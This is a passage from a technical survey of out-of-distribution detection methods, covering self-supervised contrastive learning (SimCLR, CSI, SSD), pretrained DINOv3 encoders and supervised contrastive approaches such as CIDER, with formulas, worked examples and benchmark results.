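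They then trained a simple model on the VGG-13 networks to choose a shortlist of scores using only measurements of collapse, and applied it to ResNet-18 networks. Using the best score on each shortlist, instead of the strongest single score everywhere, reduced the shortfall from the best of all 22 scores by 55 to 80%. This comparison favors the shortlists, because each held about eight scores and finding the best of them requires unknown inputs. For near-OOD inputs, the average shortfall was 2.08 for the single score, 1.46 for a random shortlist of the same size and 0.93 for the predicted one, so roughly half of the gain came from having several scores to pick from. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the predicted shortlist was no better than a random one. The study didn't cover networks trained with supervised contrastive learning, which produces differently shaped embeddings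 and has inspired detection scores of its own.

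## Self-supervised training without class labels

All the scores in the previous section use a network trained with class labels. Labels are expensive, and sometimes there are no classes to label, as when a factory has only photographs of defect-free parts. Self-supervised learning trains a network on the images alone, using a task whose answers a program can generate. For OOD detection, the aim is an embedding in which known images lie close together and unknown images lie outside that group.

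Most of the experiments use one-class benchmarks. A researcher picks one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the only known class, trains on its 5,000 images, and treats the other nine classes as unknown. The researcher repeats this for every class and averages the ten AUROCs.

The most direct approach is to train for compactness, by penalising the distance between each embedding $h(x)$ and a fixed centre $c$:

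$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{center}}(x) = \lVert h(x) - c \rVert^2$$

Reiss and Hoshen (2021), in *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection*, note that the network can reduce this loss to zero by outputting $c$ for every image, which maps unknown images to $c$ too. Deep SVDD trains with this loss and restricts the network's architecture to prevent this collapse, but its AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 is only 64.8, so the network needs a task that it can solve only by using the image.

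### Rotation prediction

*Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (2018) describes a training task that needs no class labels. A program rotates each training image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to predict the angle. People usually photograph objects the right way up, so the rotation is rarely ambiguous. To predict it, the network has to recognise the object and learn its usual orientation.

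Golan and El-Yaniv turned tasks of this kind into a detector in 2018. In the version with rotations, the detector turns a new image all four ways and adds up the probabilities that the network gives to the correct angles:

$$S_{\text{rot}}(x) = \sum_{r} p\bigl(r \mid \text{rot}(x, r)\bigr), \qquad r \in \{0°, 90°, 180°, 270°\}$$

A network trained only on images of dogs might assign probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.94 to the correct angles for a new dog image, for a score of 3.82. For an image of a bicycle, the probabilities might be 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, for a score of 1.8, compared with 1 for random guessing.

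Failure to predict an image's rotation indicates a new kind of object only if what the network learned from dogs doesn't help it with bicycles. If it has learned that grass belongs at the bottom of a picture, it can also orient a bicycle on a lawn, and the detector will accept the bicycle as known. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) report results consistent with this. They trained a rotation network on 30 ImageNet classes without labels. Its AUROC was 87.2 when the unknown images were flowers but 52.6 when they were scenes from Places365, where the network can probably infer the angle from the sky and ground.

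Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification*, tested a subtler case, where the known data were faces without glasses and the unknown data were faces with glasses. The rotation score had an AUROC of 51.4, close to chance. This is unsurprising because glasses don't make it harder to see which way up a face is.

To remedy this, they kept the trained network but replaced its predictions with a kernel density estimate fitted to the embeddings. The estimate places a small bump on every training embedding and adds up the bumps' heights at the new input's position. With the same network, AUROC rose from 86.8 to 89.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 51.4 to 77.4 on the faces. The embedding therefore contains information about novelty that the rotation predictions lack.

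### The SimCLR loss

Contrastive learning uses a different task, which is to match two altered copies of the same image. The best-known version is SimCLR, by Chen and colleagues (2020). It takes a batch of $B$ images and makes two random "views" of each by cropping, mirroring, shifting the colours and sometimes removing them. The network turns every view into a vector $z$. For view $i$, whose partner is view $j$, the loss is

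$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp\bigl(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp\bigl(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau\bigr)}$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The numerator measures how similar the view is to its partner. The denominator adds up this measure over all $2B - 1$ other views, including the partner. The fraction is the partner's share of the total, and the loss is small when that share is close to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the share. SimCLR averages the loss over all the views in the batch.

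A batch of two images gives four views. If the first view has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and 0.1 and −0.1 to the views of the other image, with $\tau = 0.5$, the exponentials are 4.95, 1.22 and 0.82. The partner's share of their sum is 0.71, and the loss is 0.34. Raising the similarity to the partner from 0.8 to 1 lowers the loss to 0.24. Keeping it at 0.8 and reducing the other two similarities to −0.5 lowers the loss to 0.14.

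At $\tau = 0.1$, the loss in the original situation would already be 0.001, so the network would have almost nothing more to learn from this view. *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) reports the effect in a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with CIFAR-100 as the unknown data. AUROC fell from 89.5 at a temperature of 0.5 to 85.5 at 0.1 and 66.7 at 0.001, and classification accuracy fell from 90.5% to 70.8%.

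### Alignment, uniformity and points on a circle

The logarithm of a fraction is a difference, so the loss splits into two parts:

$$\ell_i = -\frac{\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)}{\tau} + \log \sum_{k \ne i} \exp\bigl(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau\bigr)$$

The first part rewards alignment, which means giving two views of an image similar vectors. The second part rewards uniformity, because it shrinks when the vectors are far apart. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the vectors can be treated as points on a sphere. Wang and Isola (2020) proved that, as the number of other views grows without limit, the second part is smallest when the points are spread perfectly evenly over the sphere.

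Spreading images evenly helps tell known ones apart, but Sohn and colleagues argue that it is bad for detecting unknown ones. If 36 known images are points on a circle, one every 10 degrees, an unknown image is always within 5 degrees of a known one, so no threshold on distance can separate it. If the same 36 points are packed into a quarter of the circle, the other three quarters are outside the known region, and the farthest position is 135 degrees from the nearest known point.

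A real embedding space is less crowded than the circle. SimCLR vectors often have 128 dimensions, and if 5,000 points are scattered at random on a sphere of that dimension, the nearest one to a new point is typically about 70 degrees away. But the argument still holds as long as the known data are equally dense everywhere, because a density estimate then gives every input the same score.

Sohn and colleagues describe a related problem they call class collision. If all the training images show dogs, the loss pushes every dog image away from every other, whereas the centre loss pulls them together.

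Their measurements support the argument, although the embedding itself stays well short of perfect uniformity. SimCLR computes its loss on the output of the projection head, a small extra network on top of the embedding. Larger training batches made this output more uniform, and a detector that used it was only slightly better than guessing. A detector that used the embedding instead had an AUROC of 89.0 on one-class CIFAR-10. Sohn and colleagues got the best detection with small batches of 32, but batches below 16 gave the network too few images to contrast.

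### Distribution augmentation

Sohn and colleagues reduce uniformity further with distribution augmentation. They add copies of every training image rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and treat each copy as a separate image. For example, the loss pulls together two crops of an upright dog but pushes them away from the same image rotated by 90 degrees.

If each of the four orientations occupies a quarter of the circle, the rotated copies leave upright dogs only 90 degrees. The detector is fitted only to the upright images, so it treats anything that lands among the rotated copies as unknown. Training doesn't guarantee that unknown images will land there, so the method needs testing.

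These are the AUROC results with a kernel density estimate. In each case, one class is known and the others are unknown:

| Dataset | Rotation prediction | Contrastive | Contrastive with distribution augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (20 broad classes) | 84.1 | 82.4 | 86.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 95.8 | 93.6 | 94.5 |
| Cats and dogs | 86.4 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
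| Faces without glasses | 69.5 | 84.6 | 85.6 |

Distribution augmentation improved on plain contrastive training on every dataset. Rotation prediction was still the best on clothing.

Much of the benefit of rotated copies seems to come from the space they take up in the model's representation, not from their role as examples of unknown images. Sohn and colleagues got an AUROC of 90.7 on CIFAR-10 with mirror images as the only extra copies, even though a mirrored car looks like any other car and is therefore a poor example of an unknown image. Using rotations and mirror images together gave 93.7.

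### Measuring angles from the centre of the known data

Reiss and Hoshen found a more damaging form of the uniformity problem in a network already trained to classify ImageNet, where the images of a single known class occupy a small region of the sphere. When they continued training with the ordinary contrastive loss, detection quickly got worse. The loss spread the known images out, as intended, but did not bring the two views of each image closer together, and the features learned from ImageNet deteriorated.

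Their fix is to subtract the average known embedding $c$ from every vector before computing the cosine. If two known images lie 10 degrees on either side of the centre, they are 20 degrees apart as measured from the origin, and the ordinary loss pushes them further apart. Measured from the centre, they already point in opposite directions, so moving them outwards wouldn't lower the loss, and training can focus on matching the views. This mean-shifted loss reached an AUROC of 98.6 on one-class CIFAR-10. That figure isn't comparable with those in the table above, because the network had already learned from labelled ImageNet photographs, including many animals and vehicles.

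### CSI

Tack and colleagues developed the idea behind distribution augmentation at the same time as Sohn and colleagues, but with the different aim of having the rotated copies stand in for unknown images. Their method, contrasting shifted instances (CSI), pushes rotated copies away from the original and trains a small classifier to predict the rotation.

They tested which alterations work best. The table shows how well a plain SimCLR network distinguishes altered copies from originals, then the AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 when training pulls the copies towards the original and when it pushes them away. Without any of these alterations, the AUROC is 87.9.

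| Alteration | Altered copies against originals | Pulled together | Pushed apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2 | 76.5 | 94.3 |
| Shuffled pieces | 83.8 | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Part of the image cut out | 79.5 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Blur | 76.0 | 88.0 | 89.2 |
| Noise | 74.4 | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Edge filter | 69.2 | 85.0 | 88.3 |

The two alterations that are easiest to spot help most when pushed apart and do the most harm when pulled together. The order is less clear for the other four.

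The basic CSI score compares a new image $x$ with every training image $x_m$:

$$S_{\text{con}}(x) = \max_m \text{sim}\bigl(z(x_m), z(x)\bigr) \cdot \lVert z(x) \rVert$$

CSI's basic score multiplies the cosine similarity to the nearest training image by the length of the new image's vector. The full score sums this over the four rotations, adds the rotation classifier's output, and averages the result over random crops and colour changes. With the full score, CSI achieved its best-known results, AUROCs of 94.3 on one-class CIFAR-10, 89.6 on CIFAR-100 with its 20 broad classes, and 91.6 on ImageNet-30. The best earlier results in the comparison were 90.1, 79.8 and 85.7.

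With a trained CSI network, the basic score computed from one view has an AUROC of 91.3 on CIFAR-10. Averaging it over rotations and random views raises this to 93.3, and the rotation classifier alone gives 93.8. The full score uses 40 altered copies of each input, so it is slower than one pass through the network. With four copies, the AUROC drops to 92.2. Storage is less of a problem, because replacing the training embeddings with a set of cluster centres 1% as large lowers the AUROC by only 0.1 points.

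CSI also separates some similar classes poorly, which the averages don't show. Its AUROC is 67.0 with cats as the known class and dogs as the unknown class, and 69.0 with deer as known and horses as unknown. Swapping the known and unknown classes raises these scores to 90.3 and 94.2, respectively, so the difficulty of separating two similar classes depends on which one the network was trained on.

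### Why the length of a vector carries information

Length helps even though the contrastive loss uses only the cosine. Tack and colleagues suspect that lengthening vectors is an easy way to make two views more similar. For example, if two views of an image have the vectors (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3), their cosine similarity is 0.83. Increasing the first coordinate of both to 5 raises the similarity to 0.99 without changing the distance between the vectors. Training therefore tends to lengthen the vectors of known images. The network isn't trained on unknown images, so their vectors stay shorter.

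Tack and colleagues offer this as a guess, but their measurements agree with it. In a SimCLR network trained on CIFAR-10, length became better at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 as training went on. In finished CSI networks, length alone even beat the cosine:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest cosine similarity | 90.1 | 86.6 | 83.2 |
| Length | 92.7 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
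| Product of the two | 93.3 | 88.8 | 89.3 |

A vector's length helps distinguish known from unknown images only if training has made it informative. With birds as the known class, Reiss and Hoshen found that length did not separate the two in their network pretrained on ImageNet. This fits the explanation of Tack and colleagues, since training had not lengthened that network's vectors for birds in particular. A developer who changes the training method should therefore check whether length still helps.

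### SSD and the directions that matter

Tack and colleagues built their detector around one-class data, while Sehwag and colleagues focused more on known data with many classes but no labels, such as all of CIFAR-10. Their detector, SSD, trains a network with the SimCLR loss and scales the embeddings to length 1. It then clusters the embeddings with k-means, which needs no labels, and scores a new input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster.

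With embeddings from the network's last block, AUROC fell as the number of clusters rose, so all the main results use a single cluster that covers every known image.

The distance measure matters more. Sehwag and colleagues tested how well each direction of variation in CIFAR-10 embeddings separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, and found that the directions with the highest variance separated them worst. A plausible reason is that contrastive training spreads known images along the directions that distinguish them from one another, such as animal versus vehicle, and unknown images are spread along those directions too. A direction in which all known images have nearly the same value is more useful for detection, because an unknown image may have a different value.

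Ordinary distance gives the uninformative directions the most weight. Suppose known embeddings have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A typical known image might deviate from the mean by 10 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second, and an unknown image by 2 in both. The squared distances are 100.25 and 8, so the unknown image seems far more typical. Mahalanobis distance first divides each deviation by the standard deviation in that direction, which gives squared distances of 2 for the known image and about 16 for the unknown one.

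SSD's results vary greatly between datasets. The table compares it with a network that Sehwag and colleagues trained with labels and gave the same kind of score:

| Known data | Unknown data | SSD, no labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.6 | 55.3 |
| ImageNet | Textures | 95.4 | 85.1 |
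| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 45.2 | 75.5 |

Labels are not essential for the Mahalanobis score. Sehwag and colleagues report that SSD did better than labelled networks on 56% of the pairs they tried. But the Mahalanobis score is a weak choice for some labelled networks. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unknown, a labelled network scored by its maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 78.0, compared with 69.6 for SSD. On ImageNet-O, SSD was worse than guessing.

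SSD can train on unlabelled images, which are easy to collect. STL-10, another set of small photographs, has 5,000 labelled training images and a separate unlabelled set. Adding 10,000 of the unlabelled images to the training data raised SSD's AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 94.7 to 99.4.

Nobody has checked unlabelled images, so some may show unknown objects. Sohn and colleagues simulated this by mixing between 0.5% and 10% of unknown images into the training data. When they used the same mixture to train the network and to fit the detector, detection got worse as the share of unknown images rose. When they fitted the detector to a small set of clean images instead, sometimes only 50, the unknown images in the training data helped contrastive learning, because the network learned to tell them apart from the known ones. A developer with limited time for checking images should therefore spend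 it on the images used to fit the detector.

### Good features for detection and for classification

Features that are better for telling known classes apart are not always better for spotting unknown ones. In a linear evaluation, Tack and colleagues froze a network trained on unlabelled CIFAR-10 and trained only a linear classifier on top. The classifier's accuracy was 90.5% with SimCLR and 90.2% with CSI. Pushing rotated copies away therefore did not improve classification accuracy, although together with the rotation classifier it had raised the one-class AUROC from 87.9 to 94.3.

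This makes sense given what the extra training teaches. Learning to tell whether a dog is upright doesn't help the network distinguish it from a cat, but it forces the network to record how a normal dog looks as a whole. Detection and accuracy don't conflict here either, as the loss of 0.3 points is small. Both also depend on what the network has learned, and they fell together when Sehwag and colleagues lowered the temperature too far.

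### When rotation changes nothing

Rotation prediction, distribution augmentation and CSI usually rely on rotated photographs looking different from upright ones. *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* makes an exception for images that show only round objects. *Visual Anomaly Detection for Images* (2021) warns that rotation prediction may fail on symmetrical objects, and *Survey on Self-supervised Representation Learning Using Image Transformations* (2022) makes the same point about images with no clear orientation.

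If a ball looks the same at every angle, the rotation network can only guess, and its score is about 1 for known and unknown balls alike. Contrastive methods push the rotated copies away from the originals, but here the two are indistinguishable, so the methods separate images that belong together. The copies no longer occupy separate quarters of the circle, and the known images are again spread all the way around it.

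Tack and colleagues tested this with photographs of surface textures as the known data and textiles as the unknown. CSI with rotation did worse than plain SimCLR, while CSI with added noise did better. They also gave steel surfaces and aerial photographs as examples of images with no natural upright position, but did not measure detection on them. Microscope slides have no top or bottom either, so CSI with rotation should have the same problem there.

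Rotation can also help with industrial images, depending on whether it changes the images in a particular dataset. On MVTec, a collection of photographs of objects and textures with manufacturing defects, Sohn and colleagues found that distribution augmentation with rotations raised AUROC from 80.2 to 86.5. Rotation prediction reached 86.3. Both methods may work here possibly because a part photographed in a fixed position has a normal orientation, even if the part itself has no top or bottom.

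Choosing an alteration is difficult because the developer has no unknown images to test it on. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) argues that this choice can decide whether self-supervised detection works at all. The test in the first column of the CSI table requires only known images. A developer trains a plain SimCLR network and checks whether it can distinguish altered copies from originals. If it can't, the alteration is probably unsuitable. The test is only a rough guide, since cutting out part of the image was easier to detect than adding noise, but noise gave slightly better results.

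### Large encoders trained on other images

Everything so far, apart from the mean-shifted loss, trains a network on the known data alone. The alternative is to start with an encoder, a network that turns images into embeddings, that has already been trained on a much larger collection. Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020) argued for this early on in *PANDA*. They took a network trained on ImageNet with labels and continued training it with the centre loss, stopping after a few epochs, before the embeddings could collapse. The AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 was 96.2, against 90.1 for the best earlier method. Sohn and colleagues got only 80.0 on the same benchmark using ImageNet features from a ResNet-50 with no further training, though the two groups used different networks and detectors.

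Recent encoders don't need labels even for the large collection. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a self-supervised image encoder that succeeds the widely used DINOv2. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, used three sizes of DINOv3 without changing any weights. They computed one mean and one covariance matrix from the unlabelled known images and scored new images by Mahalanobis distance. These are the AUROC results, with 200 ImageNet classes as the known data in the last two columns:

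| Encoder | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 against NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 99.7 | 86.4 | 71.4 | 70.0 |
| DINOv3 base | 99.0 | 92.3 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| DINOv3 large | 98.3 | 97.0 | 86.5 | 90.8 |

On near-OOD images, the largest encoder did far better than the smallest. It also beat SSD and CSI, which were trained on CIFAR-10 itself and reached AUROCs of 90.6 and 89.2 with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. On house numbers, a far-OOD test, larger encoders did slightly worse, but scores were already close to the maximum.

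Barkley and colleagues also tested a second, more elaborate detector, ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the embeddings and checks whether a new embedding looks typical in its immediate surroundings. Its average AUROC on the two ImageNet tests was 9.3 points lower than Mahalanobis distance with the small encoder and 3.7 points higher with the medium one. With the large encoder, the two differed by half a point. The choice of score seems to matter much less with a good enough embedding than it did for the classifiers in the previous section, though two detectors are a small sample.

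Frozen encoders had previously given weak near-OOD results, and Fort and colleagues (2021) argued that large transformers need fine-tuning with labels to do well at near-OOD detection. ReSCOPED on the large DINOv3 reached 94.3 with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unknown, compared with 69.6 for SSD. This is close to the results of the fine-tuned networks.

The same approach works on text. CLINC150 is a set of user requests, some with intents that are not on the system's list. Using Mahalanobis distance on embeddings from the Qwen3 language models, AUROC rose from 85.6 for the smallest model tested to 90.3 for the largest. ReSCOPED did about as well and took 5.4 milliseconds per request, so a system could refuse a request before the model starts writing an answer.

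It's less clear how well these results apply to objects that are also new to the encoder. An encoder trained on a huge collection of photographs has probably seen many of the classes the benchmarks treat as unknown, and may already place them in regions of their own. Barkley and colleagues do not list this among their limitations. Prior exposure helps a food classifier reject selfies, since faces are common in any large collection. But a high AUROC on CIFAR-100 or NINCO is weaker evidence that a detector will catch a rare defect or an unfamiliar piece of road debris. A developer would need to test the detector on images the encoder is unlikely to have seen, which are hard to identify when the training collection is too large to search by hand.

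## Contrastive training with class labels or captions

Without labels, contrastive training pushes each known image away from all the others, even those of the same class. If a developer has class labels, the loss can treat all images of dogs as matches for one another. The known images then form a tight cluster for each class instead of one spread-out cloud, and developers hope that unknown images will land between the clusters.

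### The supervised contrastive loss

*Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) extends the SimCLR loss to labelled images. Let $P(i)$ be the set of all other views in the batch with the same label as view $i$. The loss for view $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp\bigl(\text{sim}(z_i, z_p)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp\bigl(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau\bigr)}$$

As in SimCLR, the fraction is a partner's share of the total similarity. In a batch with two dog images, each dog view has three partners. Suppose their shares are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and views of cats make up the remaining 0.3. The loss is the average of the three negative logarithms, 1.77. An alternative in the same paper averages the shares before taking the negative logarithm, which gives 1.46. This version penalizes the two low shares less, and it performed significantly worse.

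Raising the similarity to a partner lowers the loss in proportion to $1/|P(i)|$ minus that partner's share. In the example, the loss pulls the two partners with a share of 0.1 closer and pushes the one with 0.5 slightly away. These effects stop when each partner has a share of one third and the cats have almost none. All images of a class therefore end up about equally close to one another and far from the other classes.

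For vectors of length 1, a vector's average similarity to several partners equals its dot product with their average. As *Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning* (2025) points out, the loss therefore aligns each view with the centre of its class. This is a problem when some images have unreliable labels or show the object poorly, because those images shift the centre too.

In the previous section, 36 known images were spread evenly around a circle, so every position was within 5 degrees of a known image. If the images instead belong to three classes, with the 12 images of each class clustered in a 20-degree arc, the gaps between the arcs can be 100 degrees wide. An unknown image can then be 50 degrees from the nearest known one.

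Ordinary classifier training groups the images of a class to some extent, but only as a by-product of separating the classes. The contrastive loss groups them deliberately, which *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes as one of the major differences between the two losses. Contrastive training produces embeddings but no labels, so developers usually train a simple classifier on the embeddings in a second stage, as *Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024) describes. *Contrastive Classification and Representation Learning with Probabilistic Interpretation* (2022) reports that, with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this two-stage method raised accuracy by 0.5% over the best ordinary training.

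Two detectors use this training unchanged. SSD+ is the version of SSD that uses labels, and it keeps SSD's Mahalanobis score. KNN+, by Sun and colleagues (2022), uses the KNN score.

### How CIDER works

Ming and colleagues argue that the supervised contrastive loss separates classes well enough for classification but not for detection. Their method, CIDER, makes the distance between classes an explicit objective.

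CIDER scales every embedding $z$ to length 1, so only its direction counts. Each class $c$ has a prototype $\mu_c$, also of length 1, which marks the centre of the class. CIDER models the embeddings of a class with a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of a round normal distribution:

$$p(z \mid c) = Z_d(\kappa)\, \exp\bigl(\kappa\, \mu_c^{\top} z\bigr)$$

Here $\mu_c^{\top} z$ is the cosine of the angle between the embedding and the prototype, and $Z_d(\kappa)$ makes the total probability 1. With $\kappa = 0$, the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere, and a larger $\kappa$ concentrates them around the prototype. CIDER uses $\kappa = 10$. At 30 degrees from the prototype, the density is then 26% of its peak, and at 60 degrees it is 0.7%.

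If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule turns these densities into class probabilities. The compactness loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class $c(i)$, with $\tau = 1/\kappa$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\bigl(z_i^{\top} \mu_{c(i)}/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \exp\bigl(z_i^{\top} \mu_j/\tau\bigr)}$$

This is the ordinary classification loss with scaled cosines as logits. If an image has a cosine of 0.9 with its own prototype and 0.1 and 0 with two others, scaling by 10 gives logits of 9, 1 and 0. The loss is then about 0.0005, although the image is still 26 degrees from its prototype, and moving it closer would barely reduce the loss. Despite its name, the loss mainly rewards an image for being much closer to its own prototype than to the others.

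The loss also doesn't make the embeddings follow the distribution that motivates it. CIDER's embeddings have 128 dimensions. In a von Mises-Fisher distribution of that size with $\kappa = 10$, a typical point is about 85 degrees from the prototype, because the sphere has much more area far from the prototype than near it. In CIDER's CIFAR-10 network, the embeddings of known images are only about 21 degrees from their prototypes. The formula works as a classifier, but it doesn't estimate how probable an embedding is.

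The dispersion loss pushes the prototypes of the $C$ classes apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disp}} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \log m_c, \qquad m_c = \frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{b \ne c} \exp\bigl(\mu_c^{\top} \mu_b/\tau\bigr)$$

The exponential gives the closest pairs the most weight. If a prototype has a cosine of 0.6 with one neighbour and 0 with another, the two terms are about 403 and 1, so nearly all of the push acts on the close pair. Ming and colleagues give the example of a fox as an unknown animal between cats and dogs. If the cat and dog prototypes are 40 degrees apart, a fox halfway between them is 20 degrees from each, no farther from the cat prototype than a typical cat is. If the prototypes are 90 degrees apart, the fox is 45 degrees from each.

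There is a limit to how far apart prototypes can spread. The squared length of the sum of $C$ unit vectors cannot be negative, so the average cosine between pairs of them is at least $-1/(C-1)$. This corresponds to an angle of 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.6 degrees for a hundred.

CIDER adds the dispersion loss to twice the compactness loss. Recomputing the prototypes from all the training images would be slow, so it keeps a moving average, which it updates with each new embedding $z$ of class $c$ and rescales to length 1:

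$$\mu_c \leftarrow \text{normalise}\bigl(\alpha\, \mu_c + (1 - \alpha)\, z\bigr)$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, the setting for CIFAR-10, a new image contributes 5% of the sum before rescaling. On CIFAR-100, $\alpha = 0.5$ worked best, so a new image contributes half. The dispersion loss affects the prototypes only through the embeddings that enter the average. When Ming and colleagues let the optimiser adjust the prototypes directly, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was about five points worse.

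At test time, CIDER uses the KNN score and no longer needs the prototypes. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, $k$ is 300, so an input scores well only if it is close to many known images.

### Where the unknown images land

Neither loss includes unknown images. Training moves the embeddings of known images and their prototypes, and the resulting weights determine where an unknown image is embedded. If foxes activate the same features as dogs, pushing the dog prototype away from the cats moves the foxes along with the dogs.

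Ming and colleagues measured the angles in networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how much farther unknown images are from the nearest prototype than known images are, averaged over five unknown datasets:

| Training | Angle between prototypes | Known images to their own prototype | Extra angle for unknown images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° |
| Supervised contrastive | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° |
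| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° |

On average, the unknown images ended up farther from the clusters. The clusters hardly became tighter, so most of the change came from the distance between classes and the position of the unknown images. But a larger average angle doesn't guarantee better detection. On CIFAR-10, SSD+ had an average AUROC of 97.4 and CIDER 97.3. AUROC depends on how much the scores of known and unknown images overlap, and an average angle gives little information about the unknown images closest to a cluster.

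CIDER's best-known results, from 2022, use CIFAR-100 as the known data and five sets of unknown images. MSP uses an ordinary classifier, and SSD+ and KNN+ share a network trained with the supervised contrastive loss:

| Method | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC | AUROC on Places365 | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.1% | 75.3 | 74.2 | 74.6% |
| SSD+ | 67.2% | 85.9 | 79.9 | 75.1% |
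| KNN+ | 60.2% | 86.1 | 77.6 | 75.1% |
| CIDER | 46.9% | 87.7 | 73.4 | 75.4% |

About half of CIDER's lead over KNN+ in average FPR95 comes from LSUN, a dataset of scene photographs, where the rate is 49.0% for KNN+ and 16.2% for CIDER. CIDER's lead in average AUROC is only 1.5 points, and it has the lowest AUROC in the table on Places365, which also consists of scenes.

The dispersion loss seems to be responsible for both results. With the compactness loss alone, AUROC was 79.6 on Places365 and 85.8 on LSUN. Adding the dispersion loss, which spreads the known classes apart, lowered AUROC to 73.4 on Places365 and raised it to 96.3 on LSUN. Chance may have contributed, since the AUROC on Places365 had a standard deviation of 3.9 points over three runs of CIDER. With the dispersion loss alone, the network had an average AUROC of 54.1 and labelled only 2.0% of known images correctly, because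 nothing tied the images to the right prototypes.

Accuracy on known classes rose slightly with both kinds of contrastive training. However, Ming and colleagues trained the contrastive networks for 500 passes through the data and the ordinary classifier for 200, so the longer training may explain some of the gain.

### What class labels add to the embedding

To find out what labels contribute, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, trained three kinds of ResNet-50 network on each of five datasets. One was an ordinary classifier. Another used MoCo, an instance-level method that matches two views of the same image, as SimCLR does. The third used the supervised contrastive loss, which works at the level of classes. These are some of the AUROC results with a Mahalanobis score that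 uses a separate covariance matrix for each class:

| Known data | Unknown data | Ordinary classifier | Instance-level | Class-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | 93.1 | 98.8 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 89.1 | 90.8 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.5 | 78.4 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 85.8 | 82.8 | 81.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.1 | 61.4 | 74.6 |

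Instance-level training can compete when the unknown images look very different from the known ones, but it falls well behind when the two datasets are more similar. It also needs labels at the scoring stage. With a kernel density estimate, which ignores the classes, its AUROC did not exceed 66 on any pair of datasets.

Keshtmand and colleagues looked for an explanation in the spectrum of the embeddings. A singular value decomposition finds the directions in which the training embeddings vary and assigns each a singular value, which is larger when they vary more. Dividing the $D$ singular values by their sum gives shares $s_1, \dots, s_D$. The spectral decay measures how unequal these are:

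$$\rho = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \log \frac{1}{D\, s_i}$$

If all directions have the same share, $\rho$ is 0. Four directions with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give a $\rho$ of 0.12. If one direction has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, $\rho$ is 2.08.

The instance-level network had the lowest $\rho$ on every dataset, which makes sense because distinguishing thousands of images takes many features. The class-level network had a lower $\rho$ than the ordinary classifier on every dataset except CIFAR-100.

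The instance-level network had the most directions but did worst on the similar pairs, so having many directions isn't enough. Its features seem to reflect what the known images have in common more than what distinguishes the classes. Keshtmand and colleagues compared the distribution of each CIFAR-10 class with that of the whole training set, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergences summed to 44 across the classes with instance-level training and 194 with class-level training. If the known classes largely overlap, an unknown class that shares their general appearance can overlap with them too.

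The same comparison helps predict which label an unknown image will get. Unknown images tended to get the label of the least distinctive class, the one whose distribution was most like that of the whole training set.

### Neural collapse and lost features

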